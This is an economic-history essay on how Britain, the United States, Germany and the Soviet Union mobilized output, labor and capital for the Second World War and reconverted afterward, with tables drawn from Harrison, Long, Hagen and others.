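Klemann judges that exploitation largely failed. The occupied economies together were about twice the size of Germany's, yet they covered less than 30 percent of its war spending. Germany spent about 70 percent of its output on the war, so their contribution was at most about a fifth of German output, or a tenth of their own prewar output. This is compatible with Liberman's conclusion. Conquest yielded a lot in the industrial west but little overall, because so much of the conquered territory was poor, devastated or both.

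### What each country diverted at home

The next table shows war spending with net imports removed. All figures are percentages of net output, so the Soviet ones are higher than the familiar 61 and 56 percent for 1942, which are shares of GNP.

| | Used for the war | From abroad | From own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1940 | 48 | 17 | 31 |
| Britain, 1943 | 57 | 10 | 47 |
| Soviet Union, 1942 | 65 | 5 | 60 |
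| Soviet Union, 1943 | 65 | 11 | 54 |
| Germany, 1943 | 76 | 16 | 60 |
| United States, 1944 | 47 | −6 | 54 |

At their peaks, the four countries used resources equal to 47 to 76 percent of their net output for the war, but diverted only 47 to 60 percent from their own production. Foreign supplies thus account for more than half of the gap between the most and least mobilized countries. When only domestic production is counted, the United States ranks third instead of last, close behind the Soviet Union and Germany.

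Imports also explain part of the German increase over time. Between 1939 and 1942, the share of net output that Germany used for the war rose by 44 percentage points, of which only 28 came from its own production.

The results for the three importing countries are again minimums, because Britain, for example, might have responded to a loss of foreign food partly by cutting consumption further.

But the deduction for Germany may be too small. Much of the money it took from occupied countries paid for goods that its forces used there, which never entered Germany and hardly affected its trade balance. Scherner and White report that foreign funds covered between a quarter and a third of German war costs, whereas Harrison's figures for 1943 imply a fifth. If their range held for 1943, Germany's own contribution would fall from 60 percent of net output to between 51 and 57 percent, about the same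 as the American peak.

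## Added labor and neglected capital

Even excluding foreign supplies, each of the four powers put about half or more of its net output into the war at its peak. Some of this output came from people who had not worked before or were working longer hours. Governments also freed resources by not replacing houses, cars and machines as they wore out. These two sources spared civilians some cuts in consumption, but they were limited.

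### Where the extra workers came from

Long (1952) estimated in *The Labor Force in War and Transition* that American labor, including soldiers, grew from the equivalent of 45 million full-time workers in April 1940 to 70 million in April 1945. Over 5 million of the increase came from longer hours, nearly 8 million from the unemployed, and 11.5 million from growth in the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one).

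The next table uses figures from two chapters of Long's book, *The Labor Force in Mobilization* and *The War Peak*.

| Millions of people | United States, 1940–45 | Britain, 1939–43 | Germany, 1939–43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in unemployment | 7.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Labor force growth from a larger population | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Others who joined the labor force | 8.5 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Foreign workers and prisoners | – | – | 6.0 |
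| Taken into the armed forces | 11.8 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Change in civilian employment | +7.6 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

The United States took almost 12 million people into its armed forces and still had a sixth more civilians at work than in 1940. Britain came close to replacing everyone it called up. Germany had almost no unemployed people left in 1939, so nearly every new soldier left a civilian job. Foreigners filled about three-fifths of the gap. The Soviet Union had fewer workers in 1942 than in 1940 because it had lost so much territory.

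Farms supplied workers in some countries but not in others. American farms lost almost half a million workers between 1939 and 1941, while every other major industry was hiring. Congress later exempted farmers from the draft. British farms took on workers because the country had to grow more of its own food.

### Women, students and longer hours

In the United States, the labor force gained 8.5 million people beyond what population growth explains. Of these, 4.6 million were aged 14 to 24 and 2.7 million were women aged 25 to 64. In Britain, the equivalent gain was 1.8 million, including 1.3 million women aged 25 to 64. Young people added little there because most Britons over 14 already had jobs.

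Tassava reports that almost 19 million American women worked outside the home by 1945, but only two million of them worked in war industries. A woman who took an ordinary job could still help the war effort by freeing a man for the army or an arms factory.

Long suggested that the draft itself brought American women into work, because a household with fewer men at home needed less cooking and washing. In 1940 there was one woman doing housework for every 4.4 people in private households. At that ratio, the men's departure reduced the number of women needed at home by 1.3 million between 1940 and 1945. The number actually doing housework fell by 1.7 million, which fits the theory fairly well. But the female labor force grew by 4.7 million more than population growth would explain, so most of these women must have had other reasons for joining.

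Workers also worked longer hours. The average British worker's hours had risen by 9 percent by 1943, which was about the limit given that many people also had fire-watching and Home Guard duties. Britain encouraged women with families to work part-time, and about 900,000 did so by 1944. The German working week grew by only 4 percent, to 49.5 hours in September 1941, and most of that increase had disappeared by 1944.

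### Forced labor in Germany

Germany met its labor shortage mainly with foreigners. By 1944, according to Harrison, it held 7.5 million prisoners of war and foreign workers, many of whom it had taken by force from France and eastern Europe. Long's slightly lower figures imply that they made up about a fifth of the civilian labor force.

German output in the national accounts includes what these people made in Germany. They were a fifth of the labor force, so even if they were only half as productive as other workers, they produced about a ninth of civilian workers' output. Germany's domestic contribution to the war was therefore smaller than the 60 percent of net output in the last section suggests, even before allowing for goods taken from abroad.

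The failure to recruit more Germans was long considered a weakness of Nazi policy. In July 1944 Albert Speer proposed moving 300,000 to 400,000 domestic servants into war production, without success.

However, Germany had fewer women left to recruit than this implies. In 1943, 449 of every 1,000 German women aged 14 and over were in the labor force, about the same as before the war. The wartime peaks were 423 in Britain and 370 in the United States. The German figure includes farm wives who may have done little farm work, but a nearly flat figure doesn't by itself show that German women were idle.

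### How much of American growth came from labor

These figures allow a rough breakdown of American growth between 1940 and 1945. The number of people at work or in uniform rose from 46.4 to 65.8 million, or by a factor of 1.42. Labor measured in full-time equivalents rose by a factor of 1.56, so longer hours must account for a factor of about 1.10. GDP also rose by a factor of 1.56 on Harrison's figures, which leaves nothing for productivity:

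output growth = 1.42 (workers) × 1.10 (hours) × 1.00 (output per hour) = 1.56.

By this calculation, about four-fifths of the growth came from more workers and one-fifth from longer hours.

The productivity estimate is the least reliable part. National accounts value a soldier's work at little more than pay and upkeep, so moving people into the army lowers measured output per worker. If each soldier counts as half a worker, output per unit of labor rose by about 10 percent. The highest estimates of wartime output would raise that figure further, but added labor would still explain more than half of the growth.

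American output could grow so fast largely because many people were not working in 1940. A country that began mobilizing at full employment could not repeat this.

### Soldiers, war workers and civilians

Harrison estimates the share of each country's working population that was in the armed forces or war-related industry in 1943. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| 1943 | War industry, percent | Armed forces, percent | Total, percent | War workers per soldier | Other workers per soldier |
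|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 | 16 | 35 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 45 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Soviet Union | 31 | 23 | 54 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Germany | 14 | 23 | 38 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The German industrial figure is probably too low, for the reasons given earlier. Even so, Harrison thinks Germany had too many soldiers for the number of people equipping them and could not have kept this up.

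He concludes from British experience that a country needed roughly one war worker and two civilian workers to sustain each soldier. The war worker made the soldier's equipment, and the civilian workers produced food, clothing and other necessities for both. This ratio limits the armed forces and war industry to a combined half of the working population. Britain came close to that limit. The Soviet Union exceeded it in 1943, when it was receiving substantial foreign aid and many of its people were hungry.

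The ratio also shows why adding soldiers became difficult. Another 100,000 soldiers required another 100,000 war workers and 200,000 civilian workers to support them. Once everyone who could work was working, a larger army meant producing fewer weapons or necessities.

### Britain's manpower budgets

*Manpower*, a chapter of Hancock and Gowing's official history, reports that until the middle of 1941 British factories were more often short of machine tools, certain kinds of steel, and skilled workers than of labor in general. Many could not have used more unskilled workers. Officials dealt with the skill shortage by training people and breaking complicated jobs into simpler ones, so that three skilled workers could do the work of four.

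The country could build or import more machine tools within a year or two, but it could not increase its adult population that quickly. There was a general labor shortage by July 1941. The government had already limited the army to about 2.2 million men in March, because the army was taking recruits from industries it depended on.

A later chapter, also titled *Manpower*, describes how the government began to ration manpower. At the end of 1942, the government found that the services and industries had requested nearly 2.7 million people for the 18 months to December 1943, but that it could supply only 1.6 million. Churchill proposed most of the cuts to these requests.

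| Thousands of people | Requested | Cut | Allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and shipbuilding | 509 | 75 | 434 |
| Army and its suppliers | 957 | 606 | 351 |
| Air force and aircraft production | 1,075 | 325 | 750 |
| Civil defense | 0 | 75 | −75 |
| Other | 135 | 19 | 116 |
| Total | 2,676 | 1,100 | 1,576 |

The allocation reflected the course of the war. The navy took only a small cut because submarines were the greatest danger. The army took the largest cut, which might have left it with four fewer divisions. The air force expected to have 89 fewer squadrons than planned by mid-1944.

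The gap between requests and supply overstates the shortage because departments had inflated their requests. By July 1943 the government had cut the aircraft industry's allocation of extra workers from 503,000 to 259,000 because it had concluded that the industry could meet its program with far fewer.

Labor was still short. By summer 1943, recruits from outside the labor force no longer made up for people leaving it. For 1944 the services and industries requested another 1.19 million people, while the government expected the working population to fall by about 150,000. The government then assumed for planning purposes that Germany would be defeated in 1944, which let it move workers from making weapons that would arrive too late into the forces, coal mining and transport.

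Manpower budgets became the government's main way of planning the whole economy, because every activity needed workers. Hancock and Gowing say that by the end of the war the budgets influenced everything from the number of bombers over Germany to the clothing ration. The government was good at filling the armed forces' quotas, finding 1,161,000 recruits in the 18 months of the first budget against a final target of 1,160,000. It had less success with civilian industries, where it placed few contracts and had less control.

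The United States came closer to a labor limit than its large reserves might suggest. Long reports that labor became an "ultimate" limit on production in autumn 1943, though the worst had passed by spring 1944. But Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, wrote that shortages were only local. High turnover made these shortages worse. About half of all manufacturing workers quit each year between 1943 and 1945. Boeing's Seattle plant hired 250,000 people in three years but had only 39,000 workers in mid-1943.

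### Capital that wore out

A country can also release labor and materials by investing less. Net investment is new capital minus the wear on existing capital, so when it is negative, the capital stock shrinks.

The table below sets the British figures from the official history beside a rough estimate for the United States. Consumption and military spending took 74 percent of American output in 1941, and private investment might have taken 15 of the other 26 points. It fell by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943 while GDP grew by 28 percent, so its share in 1943 was

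15 × 0.36 / 1.28 = 4 percent.

The following results assume that American capital wore out at a rate of about 7 percent of output a year, as Soviet capital did.

| Net investment, percent of output or national income | 1939 | 1941 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6 | −5 | – |
| United States, private only | – | 8 | −3 |

Cutting investment freed about 11 percent of output in each country. The assumed rate of wear affects the level of the American figures but not the size of the change. The American estimate leaves out government-built war plants.

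In Britain, about 6 of the 11 points came from no longer adding to the capital stock, and the country could have gone on this way without becoming poorer. The other 5 came from letting existing capital wear out. Britain also obtained 12 percent of national income abroad by selling assets and borrowing, so in 1941 it ran down its wealth by 17 percent of national income, equal to a third of that year's war spending.

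Governments mostly chose to neglect capital they did not need for the war. The British building and civil engineering workforce fell to 42 percent of its prewar size, and many of the remaining workers were building camps and airfields. Hardly anyone built new houses for civilians. With almost no new cars on sale, the average American car aged nearly a year with every year of war.

Britain also restricted industrial investment. According to Harrison, officials judged a project partly by whether it would pay for itself before the war was expected to end. Some new arms factories in Britain and the United States still could not operate for lack of workers or materials, so the effort of building them was wasted. Harrison thinks such cases were not typical.

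Germany kept investing heavily in industry. In his 1998 overview, Harrison describes this investment as an effective response to Allied bombing, and reports that Germany had at least as much industrial capital after the war as before it. The investment reduced current weapons production because new factories used workers and steel that could have gone into weapons. All the major powers ended the war with more machine tools than they started with. Losses of housing, household goods, vehicles and ships were more likely to last.

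### How long neglected capital can pay for a war

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and has capital worth 200, of which 4 percent wears out annually. It must spend 8 a year on replacement to keep output steady, which leaves 92 for everything else. If it stops replacing capital, it can use the whole 100 in the first year, but its capital then shrinks by 4 percent a year and output falls too. The table assumes that losing 1 percent of capital reduces output by about 0.3 percent, matching the weight of 0.3 on capital in the earlier productivity calculation.

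| Year | Capital at start | Output | Gain compared with 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 192 | 98.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 184 | 97.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 177 | 96.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 170 | 95.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 163 | 94.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 157 | 92.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 150 | 91.8 | −0.2 |

Over the first seven years, the gains from not replacing capital add up to 31 percent of a year's output. If the war takes 45 percent of output, that is enough to supply it for about eight months. In the eighth year, the country has less to use than if it had kept replacing its capital. After four years, it has gained 25 percent of a year's output, but restoring its capital would take 30 percent.

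Neglecting existing capital therefore covers less than a fifth of such a burden, even in the year when it frees the most output. A growing economy can free more at first, as Britain did, by also stopping the investment that was adding to its capital.

The calculation treats all capital as equally useful for current production. An old house or car still provides most of its services, and its wear hardly affects the output of tanks, so a country that neglects mainly houses and cars can do so for longer than the table suggests. If it neglects power stations or railways, production may suffer much sooner.

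## Return to civilian production, 1945 to 1947

Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan in August. Each country then had to make a second large reallocation of output, from weapons back to civilian goods. In the United States this took about a year, roughly half as long as the main shift into war production. Hagen and Kirkpatrick (1947) give the figures by quarter in *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period*.

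| United States | First half 1945 | July–Sept. 1945 | Oct.–Dec. 1945 | Jan.–March 1946 | April–June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces, millions | 12.2 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Civilian employment, millions | 51.6 | 49.8 | 49.3 | 51.2 | 52.9 |
| Unemployed, millions | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Federal spending, percent of GNP | 45 | 37 | 27 | 17 | 15 |
| War spending, percent of GNP | 42 | 34 | 23 | 13 | 10 |

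The military burden fell by 32 percentage points in little more than a year. It had taken two years, from 1941 to 1943, to rise by about as much.

Employment followed a similar pattern. Higgs added up soldiers, war workers and the unemployed to measure the share of the labor force that was not producing civilian goods. This share was over 40 percent in each year from 1943 to 1945, and about 10 percent in 1946 and 1947. Between mid-1945 and mid-1947, the number of people in the armed forces or in military work fell from 25.8 million to 3.2 million, while unemployment rose by only 1.4 million.

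### Forecasts of mass unemployment

Many economists had expected much worse. In 1943, Paul Samuelson warned that if the war ended within six months and the government hurriedly demobilized, dropped price controls and cut its deficit, the result would be "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation which any economy has ever faced" (quoted on the economics website Econlib, 2010). The war lasted almost two more years, but the government largely did the other things he described. The Money Illusion's blog post *1946* notes that the federal budget went from a deficit of over 20 percent of GDP in fiscal 1945 to a surplus in fiscal 1947. Other forecasts of postwar unemployment ranged from 8 million to 20 million, according to the commentary site Brave New Europe.

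Everett Hagen, an economist at the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, prepared the best-known forecast just after Japan's surrender, using projections from economists across the government. In *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period* (1949), Michael Sapir, who had worked on a similar forecast, compared Hagen's with what happened. The last column of the table below shows how much each error added to forecast unemployment.

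| January–March 1946, millions | Forecast | Actual | Effect on forecast unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force, including soldiers | 62.8 | 59.2 | +3.6 |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 | −3.0 |
| Civilian employment | 46.5 | 51.3 | +4.8 |
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 2.7 | +5.4 |

The forecasters underestimated both how many people would leave the labor force and how quickly the army would shrink. These errors nearly canceled out, so even with the true sizes of the labor force and the army, they would still have forecast 7.5 million unemployed. Their main mistake was underestimating civilian employment by almost 5 million jobs.

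Some forecasters did better. W. S. Woytinsky, who studied the aftermath of earlier wars, predicted 2.3 million unemployed in August 1946, and the actual number was 2.1 million. But he expected even lower output than Hagen did, and his unemployment forecast was accurate partly because he overestimated the fall in productivity. Lawrence Klein came close with an unpublished statistical model, so the use of models does not by itself explain Hagen's error.

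### Where the jobs came from

Sapir recalculated the forecast several times, correcting a different error each time.

| GNP, $ billion at annual rates | Oct.–Dec. 1945 | Jan.–March 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 165 | 162 |
| With correct investment, government and other independent spending | 173 | 167 |
| With correct income after tax | 171 | 172 |
| With a better rule for how much consumers spend | 177 | 170 |
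| Actual | 185 | 184 |

No single correction closes the gap. Part of it is inflation, because the forecast used early 1945 prices.

Forecasters underestimated consumer spending because they expected wartime saving to continue. Since 1942, people who could not buy cars had mostly saved the money, and forecasters assumed they would keep doing so until factories could make enough cars again. Instead, people spent more on clothing, food and restaurant meals. Between the first half of 1945 and the first quarter of 1946, annual government spending fell by $59 billion, while consumer spending and private investment each rose by about $18 billion.

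The usual explanation for the spending, which the president's Council of Economic Advisers gave in December 1946, is that people had postponed purchases and built up savings during the war. Coolidge Review's *The Mystery of the Missing Depression* objects that consumer spending offset no more than a fifth of the fall in government spending from 1945 to 1946, and that the main surge came later, when unemployment had long been low. The quarterly figures weaken this objection, because consumer spending had already offset about 30 percent of the government's cuts by early 1946.

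Another problem, raised by Higgs, is that households did not run down their savings. Their bank deposits and cash rose after the war, and their holdings of government bonds hardly changed. They paid for the extra consumption mainly by saving less of their current income. The saving rate fell from 20 percent in 1945 to 10 percent in 1946 and 4 percent in 1947. Wartime savings could still have raised spending, because a family with money in the bank may feel less need to save from its next paycheck. Sapir notes that the main survey of savers did not ask about this.

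Postponed demand could also have created jobs without wartime savings. *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?* (Fujita, Ramey and Roded, 2024) presents a model in which war spending crowds out houses, cars and business equipment. When the war ends, people and firms have less of these than they want, so they invest heavily. The model reproduces the investment boom without price controls, rationing or accumulated savings. However, its households know in advance when the war will end, and the paper makes investment respond far more strongly than usual in order to match the speed of the recovery. The model therefore shows that a shortage of capital could have produced the boom, but it does not independently explain the boom's speed. It also leaves out the Federal Reserve's policy of keeping interest rates well below inflation.

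Congress cut taxes by more than forecasters had assumed, and payments to veterans were also higher than assumed, so people had more to spend. Until it expired at the end of 1945, the excess profits tax also gave companies a reason to keep workers while they retooled. The most heavily taxed companies could deduct wages from profits that would otherwise have gone mostly to the government, so an extra $100 of wages cost them only $14.50, according to Hagen and Kirkpatrick. Hagen and Kirkpatrick thought that firms making durable goods kept nearly a million more workers than forecast in late 1945, partly for this reason.

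Foreign demand also contributed. The trade balance moved from a small deficit in the first half of 1945 to a surplus of $7.4 billion a year by the spring of 1946, although some of the change came from reclassifying military shipments as exports.

Cheap government plants probably mattered less at first. The forecasters had expected firms to meet some of their needs with surplus war plants and equipment, but Sapir reports that these sold slowly and that firms bought more new equipment than expected.

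Higgs's own explanation is that businesses became confident that the government would respect their property. *Expectations of a Post-WWII Depression* summarizes the argument: Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, was more pragmatic than Roosevelt, and people invested because they had reasonable prospects of profit. Stock prices rose by more than a fifth in 1945, which fits this view, but investors could also have been expecting lower taxes and strong sales, so the effect of confidence in property rights is difficult to isolate. The end of price ceilings cannot directly explain the new jobs, because most ceilings were still in force in the spring of 1946, when civilian employment had already passed its early 1945 level. Officials had lifted many restrictions on materials by then, which probably did help.

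*The great depression of 1946* (Vedder and Gallaway, 1991) attributes the smooth transition to a fall in wages relative to productivity, which made workers cheaper to hire. Higgs rejects the calculation because it relies on the wartime output figures.

### People who stopped working and people who changed jobs

The total labor force shrank by about 10 percent between early 1945 and early 1946. Almost 20 percent of veterans said in January 1946 that they were taking a vacation before looking for civilian work. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, raised the share of men aged 20 to 24 in school from 8 percent in 1940 to 22 percent in October 1946. But most of these students enrolled that autumn, so the law explains little of the low unemployment the previous winter.

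Historians disagree about whether women left their wartime jobs by choice. A government survey found that only 34 percent of the women who had worked in war industries in spring 1945 still had a job the following winter, compared with 74 percent of the men. In other manufacturing industries, over 90 percent of both sexes were still employed. This suggests that many women in war industries lost jobs they wanted to keep. In a 1951 survey of women who had worked during the war but not after it, about two-thirds said they stopped because of family responsibilities or their family's wishes, and only 4 percent said they had been laid off or could not find suitable work. Fujita and colleagues conclude that women left work mainly for family reasons. Women answering years later may have given the reason that seemed most respectable, so the survey does not settle the question for former war workers.

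Most people who lost jobs quickly found others. Fujita and colleagues used a 1951 survey of American cities to reconstruct monthly work histories for over 7,000 people. Of those laid off in 1945 and 1946, 71 percent went straight to a new employer, 13 percent became unemployed and 16 percent left the labor force. In a smaller group laid off around the end of the war, 86 percent had work a year later, and nearly four-fifths of those had changed industry. They typically moved to somewhat lower-paid occupations. The survey covered only people who worked in 1950, so it leaves out women who had left the labor force for good and probably makes the transition look easier than it was.

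Manufacturers had less to learn than in 1942, because many were returning to products they already knew how to make. The War Production Board had also let some firms start retooling in 1944. In a 1947 study that Fujita and colleagues cite, about half the industries that had to reconvert expected to break even within a month, and all expected to reach full capacity within a year.

### Why measured output fell

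Official estimates of the fall in real output in 1946 range from 9 to 21 percent, depending on the version of the accounts. Brave New Europe calls this a deep recession, but private output rose by about 30 percent in the series that shows the largest fall in total output.

Total output can fall while civilians get more, because total output includes everything the government buys. Suppose an economy produces 40 units for the war and 60 for civilians, and a year later produces 5 for the war and 75 for civilians. Total output has fallen by a fifth, but civilian output has risen by a quarter.

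Official statistics overstated postwar inflation and understated the growth of civilian output to the extent that hidden wartime price increases showed up only in 1946. Private output grew by 34 percent between 1945 and 1947 when adjusted for inflation using official prices. Higgs put the growth at 45 percent if prices actually rose by 10 percent.

Some of the fall in total output was probably real, though Higgs considered it an artifact of wartime accounting. The number of Americans at work or in uniform fell by 12 percent between the first half of 1945 and the spring of 1946, and the average working week fell from 47 hours to 44, which together imply a fall of 17 or 18 percent in total hours. This estimate is rough, since it counts a soldier's hours like anyone else's. But with so much less work being done, we should expect a substantial fall in output, even though civilians did not have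 less to live on.

### The end of price control

Japan surrendered sooner than American officials had planned for. *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy* (1996) reports that the Truman administration had no detailed reconversion plans ready and could not agree on whether price controls would help or hinder the transition. The administration relaxed some controls but kept the general system. The cost of living rose only 3 percent between August 1945 and June 1946, though wholesale prices rose 7 percent.

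The price control law expired at the end of June 1946, after Truman vetoed an extension he considered too weak. Congress passed another weak version in late July. When ceilings on meat returned, farmers held back their cattle and butchers ran out of meat. Truman freed meat prices in October and all other prices except rents, sugar and rice in November.

Tassava reports annual inflation of 28 percent for the second half of 1946. Some of it was new, as people with plenty of money competed for scarce goods, and the rest was wartime inflation that had been hidden until then. Friedman and Schwartz estimate that prices rose 9 percent between 1945 and 1947, less than half the official increase for private output. Either way, the increase reduced the value of wartime savings.

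### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain also moved people back to civilian work quickly. Its armed forces shrank from about 5 million in mid-1945 to about 2 million a year later, and unemployment stayed low. British consumers gained much less from this than American consumers did. When the United States ended Lend-Lease in August 1945, Britain needed an American loan of $3.75 billion to keep importing, and it had to export far more than before the war to pay for its imports. Export volume had fallen to less than a third of its prewar level by 1944. It was back to about the prewar level in 1946, but the government wanted to raise it by another three-quarters, so many of the goods that released workers made went abroad.

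The British government began rationing bread in July 1946, which it had avoided doing throughout the war. Grain was scarce worldwide, and Britain also had to feed its occupation zone in Germany. Bread rationing lasted two years. Clothes rationing continued until 1949 and some food rationing until 1954.

The Soviet Union released about 8.5 million soldiers by 1948, but many of them returned to ruined towns and to farms without machinery or livestock. The official index of industrial output fell by about a sixth in 1946 as arms production ended. That year's drought reduced the grain harvest to around 40 million tons, less than half the 1940 figure. The government still collected grain from the farms, kept reserves and exported some, and in September it stopped bread rations for millions of people, mostly in the countryside. Most estimates put deaths in the famine of 1946–47 at between 1 and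 1.5 million. Different decisions about the available grain could have prevented many of these deaths.

The Soviet Union ended rationing in December 1947, at the same time as a currency reform that removed the excess money left from the war. The reform did not reduce wages or the first 3,000 rubles in a savings account. The United States had dealt with the same problem by letting prices rise, and Britain by keeping its controls.

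All three countries could move soldiers and arms workers into civilian jobs within a few years. Living standards recovered fastest in the United States because its farms and factories were intact, it had no large foreign debts, and it had never cut consumption deeply. Many Americans who had joined the workforce during the war could also leave it without causing civilian shortages. Britain had to use part of its released capacity to make exports to pay for imports. The Soviet Union had to rebuild what the war had destroyed, and its government gave heavy industry priority over food and consumer goods.

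## Why some economies could mobilize more than others

Italy's military burden peaked at 23 percent, while the much poorer Soviet Union's reached 61 percent. Labor reserves and neglected capital cannot explain a gap that large. Since 1945 historians have looked for the cause in geography, planning and, more recently, how rich each country was before the war.

### Nearness to the fighting and central planning

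Early accounts mostly compared the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The Soviet Union had the highest military burden and was nearest to the fighting, while the United States had the lowest and was furthest away. Danger seemed to make people accept sacrifices. But the three countries also ranked in the same order by how centrally they planned their economies, so the comparison could not separate the effect of danger from that of central planning. Germany seemed to fit both explanations, because historians then believed that party interests and rival agencies had kept it lightly mobilized until bombing and invasion forced it to mobilize further.

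Harrison's 1998 overview argues that neither explanation holds when more countries are compared. Italy's military burden fell slightly in 1943, even though the Allies invaded that year. Japan centralized its economy heavily but mobilized late. The Soviet burden jumped in 1942 while administration was still in chaos, and Germany had mobilized early despite infighting.

Japan is stronger evidence against the planning explanation than against the nearness explanation. Its war burden jumped in 1944 as American forces approached the home islands, roughly as the nearness explanation would predict. Italy fits that explanation less well.

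### Why food stopped reaching the towns

The alternative explanation is economic development, usually measured by GDP per head. In the First World War, Britain avoided starvation, while Russia could not withstand a long war. Gatrell and Harrison (1993), in *The Russian and Soviet economies in two world wars*, describe how observers before 1914 had expected the opposite, because most people in Russia grew their own food. According to Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, Britain entered the war growing 35 percent of its food and Germany 80 percent, but Germany ran short.

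Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, trace the difference in mobilization to trade between farms and towns. Peasants ate much of what they grew and sold the rest to buy cloth, tools and other manufactured goods. When war came, the army took young men and horses from the farms, which reduced the harvest. The small industrial sector turned to weapons and uniforms, so it had little left to sell to the countryside. Peasants then had less reason to sell their grain and instead ate it, fed it to their animals or stored it.

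A modest fall in the harvest could therefore cause a severe shortage in the towns. Suppose a region grows 100 tons of grain, keeps 70 and sells 30. If the harvest falls to 90 and farmers keep 75 because there is little to buy with the money from selling more, only 15 tons reach the market. The harvest has fallen by a tenth and sales by half. The army also takes its share of the grain sold before the towns get theirs.

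Broadberry and Harrison compare the peasants to a neutral country, which will not trade with a nation at war that has nothing to offer. Governments in Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany made matters worse by rationing food in the towns while trying to buy it from farmers at low fixed prices. The British and American governments paid farmers more, and farmers produced more. Britain also had unused land to bring back into cultivation, because its farming had shrunk so much in peacetime.

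Germany was much richer than Russia but still had many small, unproductive farms. It had also depended on imported nitrates, which farmers needed for fertilizer and the army needed for explosives. By the end of the First World War, hunger in German towns was as severe as it had been in Russian towns.

### Other advantages of being rich

A richer country also produces more above what its people need to subsist, and each of its farmers can feed more people, which frees workers for the army and the factories. Harrison's 1998 chapter on the Soviet Union adds that rich countries already had large metal and engineering industries, which could make modern weapons, and the commercial and administrative services that a government needs to direct resources.

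Britain's colonies show that size alone added little to an economy's capacity to mobilize. In 1913 the colonies, excluding the self-governing dominions, had about eight times Britain's population and about the same total output. But most of that output went to keeping people alive, colonial governments could hardly tax it, and it was far from the fighting. In the Second World War, Britain had less territory and output than Germany and imported much of its food and fuel, yet it mobilized without a major breakdown in the supply of either.

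Broadberry and Harrison think no country could have devoted half its income to war much before 1914. Most people were too poor, and governments without mass literacy, telegraphs, typewriters and duplicating machines could not keep track of enough resources to redirect them.

### Testing the argument

The order in which countries collapsed fits the development argument. In the First World War, Russia collapsed first, then Austria-Hungary, then Germany, which was also their order from poorest to richest. China, which Japan attacked in 1937, had a larger population, territory and total output than Japan and its colonies together, but only a third of Japan's own output per head. China's economy disintegrated. The country avoided complete defeat partly because it was too large to conquer, and the part Japan occupied was, in Liberman's words, "too poor and rebellious to exploit systematically".

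However, Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, find that the Russian economy declined no more between 1914 and 1917 than other continental economies under similar pressure. This suggests that poverty did not make Russian output fall unusually fast. The finding is consistent with the account of peasant trade, which concerns who got the food rather than how much the country produced.

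Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, tested the argument statistically with eight countries from the First World War and six from the Second. For each, he took the share of output going to the war in the first full year of fighting and subtracted the share in the year before. For most countries in the First World War, he had to use total government spending instead. He then estimated how this first-year shift depended on prewar GDP per head, whether an ocean separated the country from the war, and whether it had a Soviet-style command economy.

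Doubling GDP per head was associated with a first-year shift about 19 points larger, and being an ocean away was associated with a shift about 18 points smaller. The next table applies his equation to the Second World War, without the adjustment for a command economy.

| | GDP per head, 1938, dollars at 1990 prices | Expected first-year shift, points | Actual shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1941–42 | 6,134 | 13 | 20 |
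| Britain, 1939–40 | 5,983 | 30 | 29 |
| Germany, 1939–40 | 5,126 | 25 | 17 |
| Italy, 1940–41 | 3,244 | 12 | 11 |
| Japan, 1941–42 | 2,356 | 4 | 6 |
| Soviet Union, 1941–42 | 2,150 | 1 | 33 |

The equation fits Britain, Italy and Japan well. Germany shifted less than expected, probably because it had already raised its burden to 23 percent by 1939. The United States shifted more than expected because the equation gives distance the same weight in both wars, and distance evidently mattered less in the second.

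The Soviet Union is so far from the pattern that the whole result depends on how we treat it. With the adjustment for a command economy, the equation accounts for 82 percent of the variation between countries. Without it, the equation accounts for 43 percent, and the effect of income is no longer statistically significant. But the adjustment applies only to the Soviet Union, so making it has the same effect as dropping that country from the sample. The equation shows that the Soviet shift was about 32 points larger than income would suggest, but not that the command system was the reason.

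Other tests give mixed support. Income is a good guide to how many soldiers countries raised. Broadberry and Harrison found that in the First World War, each additional $1,000 of GDP per head raised the share of men aged 15 to 49 who served by more than 7 percentage points, after allowing for distance and how long each country fought.

The evidence that richer countries increased their output more is weaker. Across 20 cases in the two wars, a country's income and which war it was fighting in together account for three-fifths of the variation in output growth. But the richest countries were mostly far from the fighting, and once Harrison allowed for distance, income had no clear effect of its own. He also left out Italy in the First World War. Including it would have weakened the result, because the leading estimates put Italian output at least a third higher in 1918 than in 1913, though he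 suspects those estimates are wrong.

### Capacity and need

Among the four main powers, income does not predict the peak burden. The United States was the richest and had the lowest peak. The Soviet Union was by far the poorest and had a higher peak than Britain. The United States still ranks below the Soviet Union when we count only what each country financed itself.

A country's peak burden depended on what it needed to spend as well as what it could manage. In 1943 the United States spent 42 percent of its output on the war, an amount larger than Germany's entire GDP. The United States also cut its orders before its factories had reached their limit, so its peak is a minimum estimate of its capacity.

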